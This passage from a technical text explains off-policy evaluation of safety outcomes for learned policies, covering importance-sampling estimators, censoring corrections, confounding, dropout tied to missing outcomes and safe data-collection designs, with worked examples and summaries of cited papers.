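Small errors in these estimates compound because the ratios multiply over an episode. Suppose the behaviour policy goes fast 20% of the time, as in the original example, but the analyst's model estimates 25%. The reweighted estimate of ten-step survival for the target policy, which goes fast half the time, then converges to about 0.30, while the true value is 0.57. Rescaling the weights to average 1 gives 0.61, which is closer but too high.

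Logs from systems that were learning as they acted need extra care. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, point out that such systems send less and less traffic to actions that have performed badly, so the estimates for those actions have large errors. Those may be the actions that matter most in a safety evaluation. Zhu and Kveton also cite work that found significant bias in simple averages of adaptively collected data.

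Methods that learn a Q-function from single transitions can work without the action probabilities, but they still need coverage. Chen and colleagues' method, for example, learns from separate transitions that may come from several unknown policies.

### Violation signals and rescoring

The log must contain a violation signal for every step, including steps without a violation. If staff file reports only when they have time, a blank entry may mean that the step was safe or that staff were too busy to report a violation. Treating blanks as zeros therefore understates the danger.

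The raw measurement is the most useful thing to store. In the walking experiments described earlier, the limit on ground-reaction force was 1.3 times body weight. If the log contains the measured forces, an evaluator can apply any limit and any severity $\lambda$ afterwards. For example, if the excess over the limit adds up to 1.7 in one run, the run's survival weight is $e^{-0.34} = 0.71$ at $\lambda = 0.2$ and $e^{-1.7} = 0.18$ at $\lambda = 1$. Rescoring needs no new runs, because the scoring rule affects neither the logged actions nor the physics. An evaluator cannot apply a limit of 1.1 or 1.5 if the log contains only a yes-or-no flag for the 1.3 limit.

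Evaluating a looser limit requires raw measurements from after each breach, which the log won't have if the runs stopped there. A log whose runs ended at the first force above 1.3 can still be used to evaluate a stricter limit, since that limit would have ended them at the same point or earlier.

### Hidden confounding and changed conditions

A confounder is a variable that influences both the choice of action and the outcome. It does no harm if the log contains it, but if it is missing, the outcomes that followed an action in the log may differ systematically from those the target policy would obtain with the same action.

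Suppose a human operator drives the delivery cart and can see whether the corridor is crowded, which it is half the time, but the log doesn't record crowding. The operator goes fast in 90% of empty corridors and 10% of crowded ones. Fast crossings collide 2% of the time when the corridor is empty and 20% of the time when it is crowded. Nine out of ten logged fast crossings took place in an empty corridor, so their collision rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. A target policy that always goes fast would collide in 11% of crossings. Coverage looks excellent because fast crossings make up half of the log, but more logging would not move the estimate away from 3.8%.

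An analyst cannot detect this problem from such a log. The best protection is to know how the actions were chosen. If software chose them using only logged inputs and its own random numbers, crowding could have influenced the choice only through those inputs. Weighting whole episodes by the recorded probabilities is then unbiased, even though crowding is missing from the log. A Q-function could still be wrong, because a state without crowding may violate the Markov assumption. Hospital records seldom offer this protection, because doctors act on things they notice at the bedside but never write down.

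Conditions can also change after the log ends. If worn tyres lower the continuation probability of "fast" from 0.90 to 0.80, the original target policy's survival at the random time falls from 0.63 to 0.46, but the estimate from the old log is still 0.63. Dates, software versions and maintenance records let an analyst check for drift within the log, but detecting a later change requires new data. The new policy can also cause a change, for example if people start to avoid a corridor because carts now drive fast in it.

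### How a record ends

A record can end in several ways, and software often stores them all as "done". A violation may have ended the run, as when a robot falls and cannot get up. A violation may have occurred earlier, with the run continuing to its planned end. Or observation may have stopped before anyone knew whether a failure would occur, which is called censoring. Common causes of censoring include discharge from hospital, a time limit and a human taking over the controls.

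| Type of record | Survival to the first violation | Survival-weighted value | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run continued after violations to its planned end | Supported | Supported for any continuation model that uses the stored signals | Supported |
| First violation stopped the run | Supported | Supported if that violation has $\alpha = 0$ | Complete only if the target policy's runs would stop there too |
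| Observation stopped early | Needs a censoring correction | Needs a censoring correction | Needs a censoring correction |

The same event can belong in different rows depending on the question. Nanayakkara's survival Q-function counts discharge from intensive care as success. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat early discharge as missing data because they want to know how a patient's condition would have developed over the full observation period. Death is a failure when the quantity is survival, but it leaves a later quality-of-life score undefined, which is a different problem from a score that exists but was not recorded.

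A time limit is the mildest form of censoring because it stops every run at the same step, regardless of how the run is going. A log with a 50-step limit supports estimates of survival up to 50 steps without correction. For survival at a random time, a share $\gamma^{50}$ of the weight falls beyond the limit, which is 0.5% at a discount of 0.9 but 61% at 0.99. A Q-function can extend the estimate past the limit if the final state resembles states that occur earlier in other runs. Marking the final state as terminal, with a value of zero, would count every run that reached the limit as a failure there.

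Human intervention is much harder to handle because operators step in when something is about to go wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, 900 finish safely, 20 end in a violation and an operator stops the other 80. The behaviour policy's survival probability is then between 0.90, if all 80 would have failed, and 0.98, if none would have. Dropping the 80 runs gives an estimate of 0.978, close to the upper limit.

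Some analysts treat a missing outcome as a special event with a large negative reward. Wang and colleagues object that the size of the penalty, such as −10 or −100, can significantly affect the estimated value.

### Correcting for censoring

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) works out the correction for a single decision. A person with recorded characteristics $x$ receives an action $a$. Let $L$ be the time of failure and $C$ the time at which observation would stop. The log contains the earlier of the two, $Y = \min(L, C)$, and a flag showing which came first. The goal is to estimate the probability of surviving beyond time $t$ under the target policy, which is the average of $S_t(x,a) = \Pr(L > t \mid x,a)$ under that policy.

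A naive analysis takes $Y$ as the failure time and averages $\omega\,\mathbf{1}\{Y > t\}$ over the log, where $\omega = \pi(a \mid x)/\pi_b(a \mid x)$ is the importance ratio. But $Y$ exceeds $t$ only if the person has survived and is still under observation. Write $G_t(x,a) = \Pr(C > t \mid x,a)$ for the chance of staying uncensored. If failure and censoring are independent given $x$ and $a$, the naive average converges to the mean of $S_t G_t$, and its bias is

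$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[S_t(x,a)\,(G_t(x,a) - 1)\big] \le 0 .$$

If the true survival probability is 0.8 and the chance of staying uncensored is 0.7, the naive estimate converges to 0.56 as the log grows. The naive doubly robust estimator, which adds an outcome model trained on the same recorded times, has the same bias.

The first corrected estimator, IPCW-IPS, divides each observed survivor by the estimated chance of having remained under observation:

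$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \omega_i\, \frac{\mathbf{1}\{Y_i > t\}}{\hat G_t(x_i,a_i)} .$$

In the example, each remaining survivor counts as 1/0.7 = 1.43 people, which restores the estimate to 0.8. The second estimator, IPCW-DR, adds a learned survival model $\hat S_t$ and uses the weighted data to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\omega_i\Big(\frac{\mathbf{1}\{Y_i > t\}}{\hat G_t(x_i,a_i)} - \hat S_t(x_i,a_i)\Big) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat S_t(x_i,a)\Big].$$

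Both estimators need coverage, independence of failure and censoring given $x$ and $a$, and a correct model of censoring. IPCW-IPS also needs correct action probabilities, while IPCW-DR needs either those or a correct survival model. The double robustness of IPCW-DR doesn't cover errors in $\hat G_t$, so a wrong censoring model can bias both estimators. $G_t$ must also be above zero, because both estimators divide by it. If observation of a certain type of patient always stops by day 3, the log can't be used to estimate their survival to day 5.

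Kubota and colleagues also derive the variance. When all the models are correct,

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\text{IPS}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[\omega^2\sigma^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_b}(\omega S_t)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(S_t^\pi(x)\big), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{S_t}{G_t} - S_t^2 ,$$

where $S_t^\pi(x)$ is the target policy's survival probability for people with characteristics $x$. IPCW-DR removes the middle term and keeps the other two. Censoring enters through $\sigma^2$. At $S_t = 0.8$ it is 0.16 without censoring, 0.50 when $G_t = 0.7$ and 2.03 when $G_t = 0.3$. Since this term appears in both variances, a good survival model does not remove the extra noise that censoring causes.

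The simulations used ten actions, logs of 500 to 10,000 people and censoring rates from 10% to 50%, with 100 trials per setting. The squared bias of the naive estimators did not shrink as the log grew, and their errors increased quickly with the censoring rate. The errors of the corrected estimators fell steadily with more data. A survival model alone had the lowest variance but remained substantially biased.

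They also built a test from records of a Starbucks rewards programme, in which the event was a customer's first purchase after an offer. They fitted a flexible model to the records, treated it as the truth, and added censoring that depended on income and age. The estimators had to use simpler linear models that left out the details of the offer.

| Estimator | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
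|---|---|---|---|
| Survival model alone | 29.2 | 1.5 | 30.7 |
| Naive reweighting | 213.7 | 3.1 | 216.7 |
| Naive doubly robust | 188.5 | 1.6 | 190.1 |
| IPCW-IPS | 1.4 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| IPCW-DR | 4.4 | 6.4 | 10.7 |

The correction cut the error by a factor of about 18 even with imperfect models, which is encouraging and matters much more than the small gap between the two corrected estimators. In both tests, however, censoring depended only on recorded characteristics and the action, so neither test covered cases where an operator intervenes because of something the log didn't record.

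Over many steps, the probabilities of staying under observation multiply. If $g_k$ is the probability that observation continues through step $k$, given everything recorded before it, a run still under observation at step $t$ needs a weight of $1/(g_0 g_1 \cdots g_t)$ in addition to its importance ratios. This is the standard extension, not a result of Kubota and colleagues. If 3% of the remaining runs are lost at each step, 74% are left after ten steps and 22% after fifty, so the weight grows from about 1.4 to 4.6. The censoring model also has to use the state as it develops, not just the starting characteristics, because discharge on day 4 depends on how the patient was doing on day 3.

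### Outcomes missing for reasons tied to their values

Wang and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion for many-step problems. They consider records that stop at some step and never resume, so the last action has no recorded reward or next state. They prove that fitting a Q-function to only the complete transitions is consistent if dropping out depends only on what the log already contains.

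The two results are compatible because they concern different naive methods. Kubota and colleagues analyse a method that treats the end of observation as a failure. The method in Wang and colleagues' theorem discards the unobserved transition. The remaining transitions are then a fair sample of those with the same state and action, which is all the Bellman equation requires. The same reasoning justifies the Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard survival estimate in medical statistics, which multiplies step-by-step survival rates among those still under observation.

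The reasoning fails if dropping out depends on the missing outcome itself. Suppose one action leads to a near-collision 10% of the time, and an operator stops the run in 80% of those cases before the next state enters the log. Near-collisions then make up only 2.2% of the recorded transitions. Wang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each recorded transition by $1/(1-\lambda_d)$, where $\lambda_d(s,a,r,s')$ is the probability of dropping out given the state, action, reward and next state. Each recorded near-collision then counts five times, which brings the share of near-collisions back to 10%. They apply the same weights to fitted Q evaluation, which learns the target policy's value function from logged transitions by repeated regression. If the operator stopped every near-collision, the log would contain none to weight, which is again an identification problem.

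$\lambda_d$ is hard to estimate because it depends on outcomes that are missing when dropout occurs. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that estimating it is impossible without extra information, even when the analyst knows the mathematical form of every distribution. They use a shadow variable, a recorded quantity that is related to the missing outcome but has no further influence on dropout once that outcome is taken into account. The analyst has to justify the choice of variable from knowledge of the field. The observed data alone cannot establish whether dropout depended on the missing values.

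A simulation tested the method on ten-step records in which higher rewards made dropping out more likely, much as healthier patients go home sooner. Ignoring the missing transitions gave a bias of −0.61 with 1,000 records. The resulting 95% confidence intervals were less reliable with the larger log, containing the true value in 90% of runs with 500 records but 82% with 1,000. The weighted estimates had almost no bias, and their intervals contained the true value in 93% to 94% of runs.

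They then analyzed intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, about 72% of whom lacked complete records for the observation period because of discharge or death. Correcting for early discharge changed the estimates very little. The value of the doctors' own policy, for example, rose from 2.36 to 2.38, with a standard error of 0.34. Because nobody knows the true dropout process in these records, they also took 4,490 complete records and removed data by a rule they chose. The doctors' policy had an estimated value of 1.08 with the complete data, 0.50 when the missing data were ignored, and 0.99 with the weighted method, although this last estimate had a standard error of 0.50. The test supports the correction when its assumptions hold, but it cannot establish that they hold in a real hospital.

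### Logs with few violations

In a log with few violations, operators' interventions can hide the remaining danger. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan et al., 2026) describes states that satisfy every limit but inevitably lead to a violation within a few steps, such as a robot moving too fast to stop before a wall. If an operator halts the robot in such a state, the log ends in a state marked safe.

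They study policy learning, but the results are also relevant to evaluation because the algorithms rely on learned estimates of danger. They removed all unsafe data from the logs of 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks and trained existing algorithms on the rest. One of these, FISOR, had an average cost of 10.7, where 1 or less counted as safe, and was safe on none of the tasks. In a separate test with a boundary that the robot must not cross, FISOR's estimate of danger could not distinguish states where the robot could still avoid crossing from states where it could not.

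Their method, PROCO, brings in knowledge from outside the log:

1. It fits a set of models of the environment's dynamics to the safe data.
2. A language model receives a verbal description of the safety limit and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter.
3. The method checks this function against up to 100 known unsafe transitions and against the safe data, and asks for a new version if it fails.
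4. It relabels the log with the new function, simulates short runs from logged states, and keeps the runs that reach a violation.

Adding PROCO lowered FISOR's average cost to 0.60 and made it safe on 15 of the 17 tasks, but also lowered its average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. Relabelling the log without the simulated runs was significantly less safe.

An evaluator could use the same steps to find hidden danger near the edge of a log, but would have to interpret the results carefully. An overly strict cost function helps a policy stay away from the limit, but in an evaluation it lowers the estimated survival probability of every policy that goes near the limit. The estimate would also depend on how well the dynamics models predict states that the log never reached. Xue and colleagues found that longer simulated runs reduced safety in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn.

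### Collecting better data without adding danger

If the existing log is inadequate, the remaining option is to collect another with a behaviour policy designed for the purpose. A common approach in industry is to follow the current policy most of the time and choose at random otherwise. Zhu and Kveton show that this generally explores less than it safely could. In their example, the current policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the new policy must earn at least 80% of the current reward, whatever the unknown rewards are. The best random mixture gives the rarest action a probability of 0.205. Their alternative first multiplies each probability by 0.8, then divides the remaining 0.2 between the two rarest actions so that their probabilities are equal. The resulting probabilities of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48 meet the same requirement, and the lowest is about a quarter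 higher than under the random mixture.

"Safe" here means that average reward does not fall too far, and no action can have a reward below zero. The design would raise the rarest action's share from 10% to 26% even if people had been avoiding that action because it injures someone. The design suits web pages, but not decisions that can cause physical harm.

Chen and colleagues account for violations when designing the behaviour policy. Their algorithm, SCOPE, looks for the policy that gives the least noisy estimate of the target policy's reward while limiting expected cost. From every state and at every step, its expected future cost may exceed the target policy's by at most a chosen margin, which they set to zero in their experiments. SCOPE estimates rewards and costs from an existing log, then works backwards from the last step, solving a small optimisation problem for each state.

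In a grid world with 27,000 states, collecting data with SCOPE incurred 0.85 times the cost of running the target policy itself, while ODI, an earlier method that only reduces variance, incurred 1.59 times the cost. In five simulated robot tasks, SCOPE matched the accuracy of 1,000 ordinary test episodes at between 43% and 75% of their cost. These savings are substantial, but SCOPE limits cost relative to the target policy, so if that policy is dangerous, the permitted level of cost is too. The method also needs a log good enough to estimate the target policy's cost, which may be the quantity in doubt. If that log is too small, Chen and colleagues recommend running the target policy itself, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a hospital ward.

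Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, measure safety against a trusted default policy instead. Their algorithm keeps a running safety budget, which is the estimated safety score of all episodes so far, reduced to allow for uncertainty, minus a fixed fraction of what the default policy would have scored. It collects informative data while the budget is positive and runs the default policy while it is negative. For a class of problems that they call tractable, the extra error compared with a safe collector that knows the noise levels in advance shrinks in proportion to $n^{-3/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of samples. The rate they give for running the target policy is slower, at $n^{-1}$. The analysis assumes that the transition probabilities are known, but few evaluators of real systems know them. The budget also lets a long series of careful episodes offset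 a dangerous one, so it suits small, recoverable harms better than serious injuries.

Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that some problems are intractable. In their example, the default action has a safety score of 0.5 and almost no noise in its reward, while another action has a score of 0 and a reward variance 250 times as large. An accurate estimate requires many samples of the unsafe action, and each one uses up budget that only safer actions can restore. No algorithm that satisfies the constraint can match the faster rate, even if it is given the noise levels in advance.

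## Reweighting logged episodes and states

Importance sampling is the most direct way to estimate a new policy's value from an adequate log. It weights each logged episode by how much more or less probable the episode would have been under the target policy, then averages the weighted outcomes. It needs no model of the environment, but its estimates can have high variance when episodes are long, because a few episodes can end up with nearly all the weight. Methods that weight individual states and actions avoid most of this problem but require stronger assumptions.

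### The change of measure

Let $f(\tau)$ be any quantity that we can compute from an episode $\tau$. Multiplying and dividing by the episode's probability under the behaviour policy turns an average over the target policy's episodes into an average over logged ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(\tau)] = \sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\, f(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\, f(\tau)\Big].$$

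Both episode probabilities contain the same starting distribution and the same transition probabilities, which cancel. Only the importance ratios remain:

$$\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \omega_0\,\omega_1 \cdots \omega_{T-1} = \omega_{0:T-1}, \qquad \omega_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

For the survival-weighted value, $f$ is the discounted sum of rewards, each multiplied by $w_t$, the product of continuation probabilities up to and including step $t$. Averaging over $n$ logged episodes gives the ordinary importance-sampling estimator:

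$$\hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \omega^i_{0:T-1} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, w^i_t\, r^i_t .$$

In the slow and fast example, the behaviour policy goes fast 20% of the time and the target policy 50%. The ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a fast step and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a slow one. A run that goes slow, fast, slow has a weight of 0.625 × 2.5 × 0.625 = 0.98, so it is about equally probable under both policies.

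This estimator multiplies the first reward by ratios for actions that came after it and could not have affected it. The later ratios add only noise, because in any state the ratio averages exactly 1 under the behaviour policy ($\sum_a \pi_b \cdot \pi/\pi_b = \sum_a \pi = 1$). The per-decision estimator leaves them out:

$$\hat J_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \omega^i_{0:t}\, w^i_t\, r^i_t .$$

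Both estimators are unbiased when the analyst knows the behaviour policy's action probabilities and the log has coverage. The analyst can estimate survival through a fixed step $t$ by averaging $\omega_{0:t}\,w_t$ alone.

The weights average 1 in expectation, but in a particular log they may average 0.6 or 1.5, and the estimate is then off by a similar factor. The self-normalised estimator divides by the weights' actual total at each step:

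$$\hat J_{\text{SN}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \frac{\sum_i \omega^i_{0:t}\, w^i_t\, r^i_t}{\sum_i \omega^i_{0:t}} .$$

The self-normalised estimator has a small bias that shrinks towards zero as the log grows. Its estimate of the survival probability always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a plain importance-weighted average can exceed 1.

The factor $w_t$ suits logs whose runs continued after violations. If violations physically ended the runs, it is replaced by an indicator $Z_t$, which is 1 while the run lasts and 0 from the step that ended it. Using both would count each failure twice, which in the example would lower the estimate of ten-step survival from 0.57 to 0.33.

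### Episodes that ended early

Episodes that have ended have no data at later steps, so software that averages only over available records will drop them without warning, which causes survivorship bias. An ended episode has to stay in the average with zero reward at every later step, and in the self-normalised estimator its last weight also has to stay in the denominator.

Three logged runs from the example were each planned for two steps. The first went slow twice and survived, with a weight of 0.39. The second went slow and then fast and survived, with a weight of 1.56. The third went fast and failed on the first step, with a weight of 2.5. The plain estimate of two-step survival is (0.39 + 1.56)/3 = 0.65, and the self-normalised estimate is 1.95/4.45 = 0.44. If the analyst drops the failed run, the numerator and denominator of the self-normalised estimate are identical, so it equals 1,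 as it would for any policy and any log with the failed runs dropped.

Keeping the last weight is correct because an ended run can be treated as moving into a "failed" state where both policies behave identically. Every later ratio is then 1, so the run's weight stays constant and the weights still average 1 at every step. Dropping the failed runs instead makes the denominator converge to the target policy's survival probability, and the estimate converge to the average reward given survival.

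In the example, the target policy's average reward given survival is 1.395/0.945 = 1.48 per step, which gives a discounted sum of 14.8. Dropping failed runs would therefore raise its estimated value from the true survival-weighted 9.33 to 14.8, and the behaviour policy's from 9.20 to 11.9. The target policy would then appear about 25% better than the behaviour policy, the same as if failures were ignored altogether, when it is actually just over 1% better.

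### How the variance grows

A weighted average is only as reliable as its weights are even. The mean squared ratio for one step of the example is

$$0.2 \times 2.5^2 + 0.8 \times 0.625^2 = 1.5625 .$$

The steps are independent because there is only one state, so each step multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.5625. Over ten steps without early endings, it reaches 87. The effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is roughly the number of episodes divided by the mean squared weight. For a log of 1,000 episodes, this approximation gives about 12. Over 20 steps, the mean squared weight is about 7,500, and the approximation gives less than one for the same log.

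The per-decision form delays this growth. In a ten-step run, the first reward's weight has a mean square of 1.56 in the per-decision form and 87 in the whole-episode form. The last reward has the same weight in both.

Reweighting loses information because a few runs receive most of the weight. A typical ten-step run in the log has two fast steps and a weight of 0.15, while a typical run of the target policy has five fast steps and a weight of 9.3. On average, only 33 of 1,000 logged runs contain five or more fast steps, and those 33 account for 62% of the total weight. If the runs were 20 steps long, only two or three of the 1,000 would contain at least ten fast steps, and they would account for 59% of the total weight.

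The runs that matter most are the rarest in the log and are usually missing from it. About 5% of the target policy's ten-step runs include eight or more fast steps, but a log of 1,000 runs has a 92% chance of containing no such run. An effective sample size computed from the log leaves out the weights of missing runs and can never fall below 1, so it tends to be too high when the estimate is least reliable. Rawat found the same problem in a simulated task, where the estimated variance of the weights from 100,000 episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32, although the true variance was about 80,000 times higher.

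In a smaller example from Rawat, the log contains few usable episodes. The target policy keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one, while the logging policy chose by coin flip. Each ratio is 2 if the logged decision matches the target policy and 0 otherwise. Only one of the twelve four-step episodes matched throughout. Its weight is 16 and its return is 2.22, so ordinary importance sampling gives 16 × 2.22/12 = 2.97, based entirely on that episode. The true value is 2.05. The per-decision estimate, which can also use episodes that matched for the first few steps, is 1.84. In a further simulation with ten-step episodes, 21 of 40 logs contained no episode that matched throughout, so the self-normalised estimator was undefined for those logs.

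The variance grows faster the more the two policies differ. Rawat shows that the mean squared ratio in a state is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence between the policies there, a measure of difference that is zero only when they agree. If the target policy in the slow and fast example went fast 25% of the time instead of 50%, the mean squared ratio would be 1.016, and 1,000 ten-step episodes would count as about 860. Importance sampling can therefore work well for small changes to an existing policy, even over fairly long runs.

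### What survival weighting changes

A survival-weighted value gives less weight to late steps, where the ratios are most erratic. The following calculations use the definitions above and are not published results. The term for step $t$ in the per-decision estimator is $\gamma^t \omega_{0:t} w_t r_t$. In the one-state example, the mean square of this term changes by a constant factor from one step to the next:

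| Treatment of failures | Factor per step | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | $\gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\omega^2]$ | 1.27 |
| Runs end at random with probability $1-\alpha$ | $\gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\omega^2 \alpha]$ | 1.16 |
| Runs continue and known $\alpha$ multiplies the reward | $\gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\omega^2 \alpha^2]$ | 1.07 |

Using known continuation probabilities gives lower variance than using sampled endings because it replaces each random outcome with its average. The estimator is still unbiased in both cases, and its variance grows more slowly, but that variance still increases without limit as the logged runs get longer.

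With known continuation probabilities and positive rewards, the variance stays finite over an unlimited horizon in a one-state problem exactly when

$$\gamma^2 \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_b(a)}\, \alpha(a)^2 < 1 .$$

With several states, it is enough for the left side of the corresponding inequality to be below a single limit, itself less than 1, in every state. The example would satisfy the condition at a discount below 0.87, or if the target policy went fast less than 47% of the time. A more dangerous action can also reduce the estimator's variance, because runs then rarely last long enough to build up extreme weights. The example would satisfy the condition if the continuation probability of "fast" fell below 0.86.

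A bounded variance does not guarantee a useful estimate, because the true value may shrink faster than the error. For example, the probability of surviving through a fixed step is multiplied by $\bar\alpha = 0.945$ with each additional step, while the mean square of its estimate is multiplied by $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\omega^2\alpha^2] = 1.32$. Relative to the squared true value, the mean square therefore grows by a factor of $1.32/0.945^2 = 1.48$ per step. This factor is never below 1, since the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean, and it equals 1 only if $\omega\alpha$ is the same for every action the behaviour policy takes.

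The target policy's true probability of surviving ten steps is 0.57. Estimating it from 1,000 logged episodes gives a standard error of 0.12 with known continuation probabilities and 0.19 with sampled endings, whereas running the target policy 1,000 times would give 0.016. At 20 steps, the true survival probability is 0.32 and the standard error with known continuation probabilities is 0.50. The estimate is then too imprecise to be useful, because its standard error is larger than the probability itself.

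### Counting failures instead of survivals

When failures are uncommon, estimating the failure probability and subtracting it from 1 often gives a more precise survival estimate. With sampled endings, each failed run contributes its weight at the step where it failed, and surviving runs contribute nothing. In the example, this lowers the standard error for ten-step survival from 0.19 to 0.10. The plain survival estimate averages the weights of the surviving runs, so random variation in those weights affects it even though most runs have the same outcome.

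Subtracting from 1 is a special case of a method that Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, analyse for single decisions. Instead of averaging $\omega r$, it subtracts a constant baseline $\beta$ from each reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

$$\hat V_\beta = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \omega_i\,(r_i - \beta), \qquad \beta^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,\, \omega r)}{\mathrm{Var}(\omega)} .$$

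Any baseline fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased because the ratios average 1, and $\beta^*$ gives the lowest variance. Jeunen and Gupta prove that, in large logs, self-normalising is equivalent to using the policy's true value as the baseline. The true value generally differs from $\beta^*$, so using $\beta^*$ gives a mean squared error at least as low. Their proof assumes bounded rewards and ratios.

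For one-step survival in the example, the gain over self-normalising is tiny:

| Estimator of one-step survival | Baseline | Variance per logged run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted average | 0 | 0.541 |
| One minus weighted failures | 1 | 0.125 |
| Self-normalised (large logs) | 0.945, in effect | 0.119 |
| Optimal baseline | 0.87 | 0.116 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from using some sensible baseline. Estimating $\beta^*$ from the same log also introduces a bias of the same order as self-normalising does, but estimating it on a separate part of the data removes this bias. Jeunen and Gupta themselves regard self-normalising as a stable and convenient default for very small samples.

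None of these choices helps if no logged run failed. Counting failures and self-normalising then both give a survival estimate of exactly 1.

### Weighting states and actions

The weights grow because they are computed over whole histories. Often, though, the current state contains everything relevant to the future, so the history does not matter. A fast step in a given state then has the same distribution of outcomes whether the run reached that state by ten slow steps or ten fast ones. In that case, we only need to know how often the target policy visits each state-action pair, relative to how often that pair appears in the log.

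Define the survival-weighted occupancy $d(s,a)$ as the expected discounted number of times that the target policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ while the run still counts. The occupancy satisfies a flow equation, which says that visits to a pair come either from the start of an episode or from an earlier step that the run survived:

$$d(s',a') = \nu(s')\,\pi(a' \mid s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\alpha(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a' \mid s') .$$

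Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of logged steps with state $s$ and action $a$. The occupancy ratio is $\zeta(s,a) = d(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, and the value is an average over single logged steps:

$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\alpha(s,a)\,r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\zeta(s,a)\,\alpha(s,a)\,r(s,a)\big] .$$

The example has only one state, so summing the flow equation over both actions gives the total occupancy $D = 1 + \gamma\bar\alpha D = 1 + 0.8505\,D$, or $D = 6.69$. The target policy divides it equally between the actions, 3.34 each. Dividing by the log's shares of 0.2 and 0.8 gives occupancy ratios of 16.7 for fast and 4.2 for slow. The weighted average of logged rewards is then

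$$0.2 \times 16.7 \times 0.90 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 4.2 \times 0.99 \times 1 = 9.33$$

(with unrounded ratios), which is the correct survival-weighted value. The same ratios also recover the survival probability at the random time, 0.632.

These weights do not compound, so their mean square is 1.5625 times their squared mean however long the runs are. In a log of 1,000 fifty-step runs that continued after modelled failures, the per-decision estimate of 9.33 has a standard error of about 3.4. Applying the occupancy ratios to the same 50,000 steps gives a standard error of about 0.05. This comparison favours the occupancy method, because it assumes that the ratios are known and a one-state problem is as easy as possible, but it shows how much the method can reduce the standard error.

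A single ratio for the whole discounted run gives survival at the random time, but survival over a fixed number of steps requires a separate ratio for each step or a state that includes the step number.

### The price of forgetting the history

Reweighting states first requires the logged state to be Markov. Suppose the cart's brakes heat up when it goes fast, but the log does not record their temperature. In a two-step run, only the second step can fail. It fails 1% of the time if it is slow, 5% if it is fast after a slow step, and 30% if it is fast after another fast step. At each step, the behaviour policy goes fast 20% of the time and the target policy 50%. The behaviour policy's fast second steps therefore have an average failure rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. Pooling those steps gives an estimated failure rate of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5% for the target policy. Its true rate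 is 9.25%, because half of its fast second steps follow another fast step. Importance sampling over whole episodes gives the correct rate because it weights episodes with two fast steps by (0.5/0.2)² = 6.25.

In *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) face this difficulty with food-delivery customers, whose beliefs about the service influence later orders but do not appear in the log. They note that without fully observed Markov states, the variance of general-purpose off-policy methods usually grows exponentially with the horizon. They therefore estimate only the effect of a very small change in the rate of delays. This avoids extreme weights but cannot evaluate a policy that behaves very differently from the current one.

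Coverage is easier to satisfy when reweighting states than in importance sampling over episodes, because the log has to contain only the individual state-action pairs, not whole sequences of them. In a log of 1,000 runs, probably none goes fast ten times in a row, but many individual steps are fast. State-action pairs that never appear in the log still have no ratio.

Finally, reweighting states requires the occupancy ratio, which depends on the environment's dynamics and has to be learned from the log, whereas episode weights can be computed directly from the action probabilities. An error in the ratio biases the estimate, and averaging more rewards with the same wrong ratio does not remove the bias.

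### A simulation of the horizon

Rawat measured the difference on an invented task based on a programme of home visits to families. The state is a family's level of functioning, from 0 (greatest need) to 4, and the action is whether to make an extra visit. Visits tend to improve functioning but impose a burden, and the reward reflects both. The behaviour policy visits families in greater need somewhat more often. The target policy visits with probability 0.9 in the two neediest states and 0.1 elsewhere. The variance of the weights depends heavily on what they compare:

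| Steps | Variance of whole-episode weights | Variance of state ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 14.4 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 256 | 1.27 |
| 32 | 73,000 | 2.92 |
| 64 | 5.8 billion | 6.28 |

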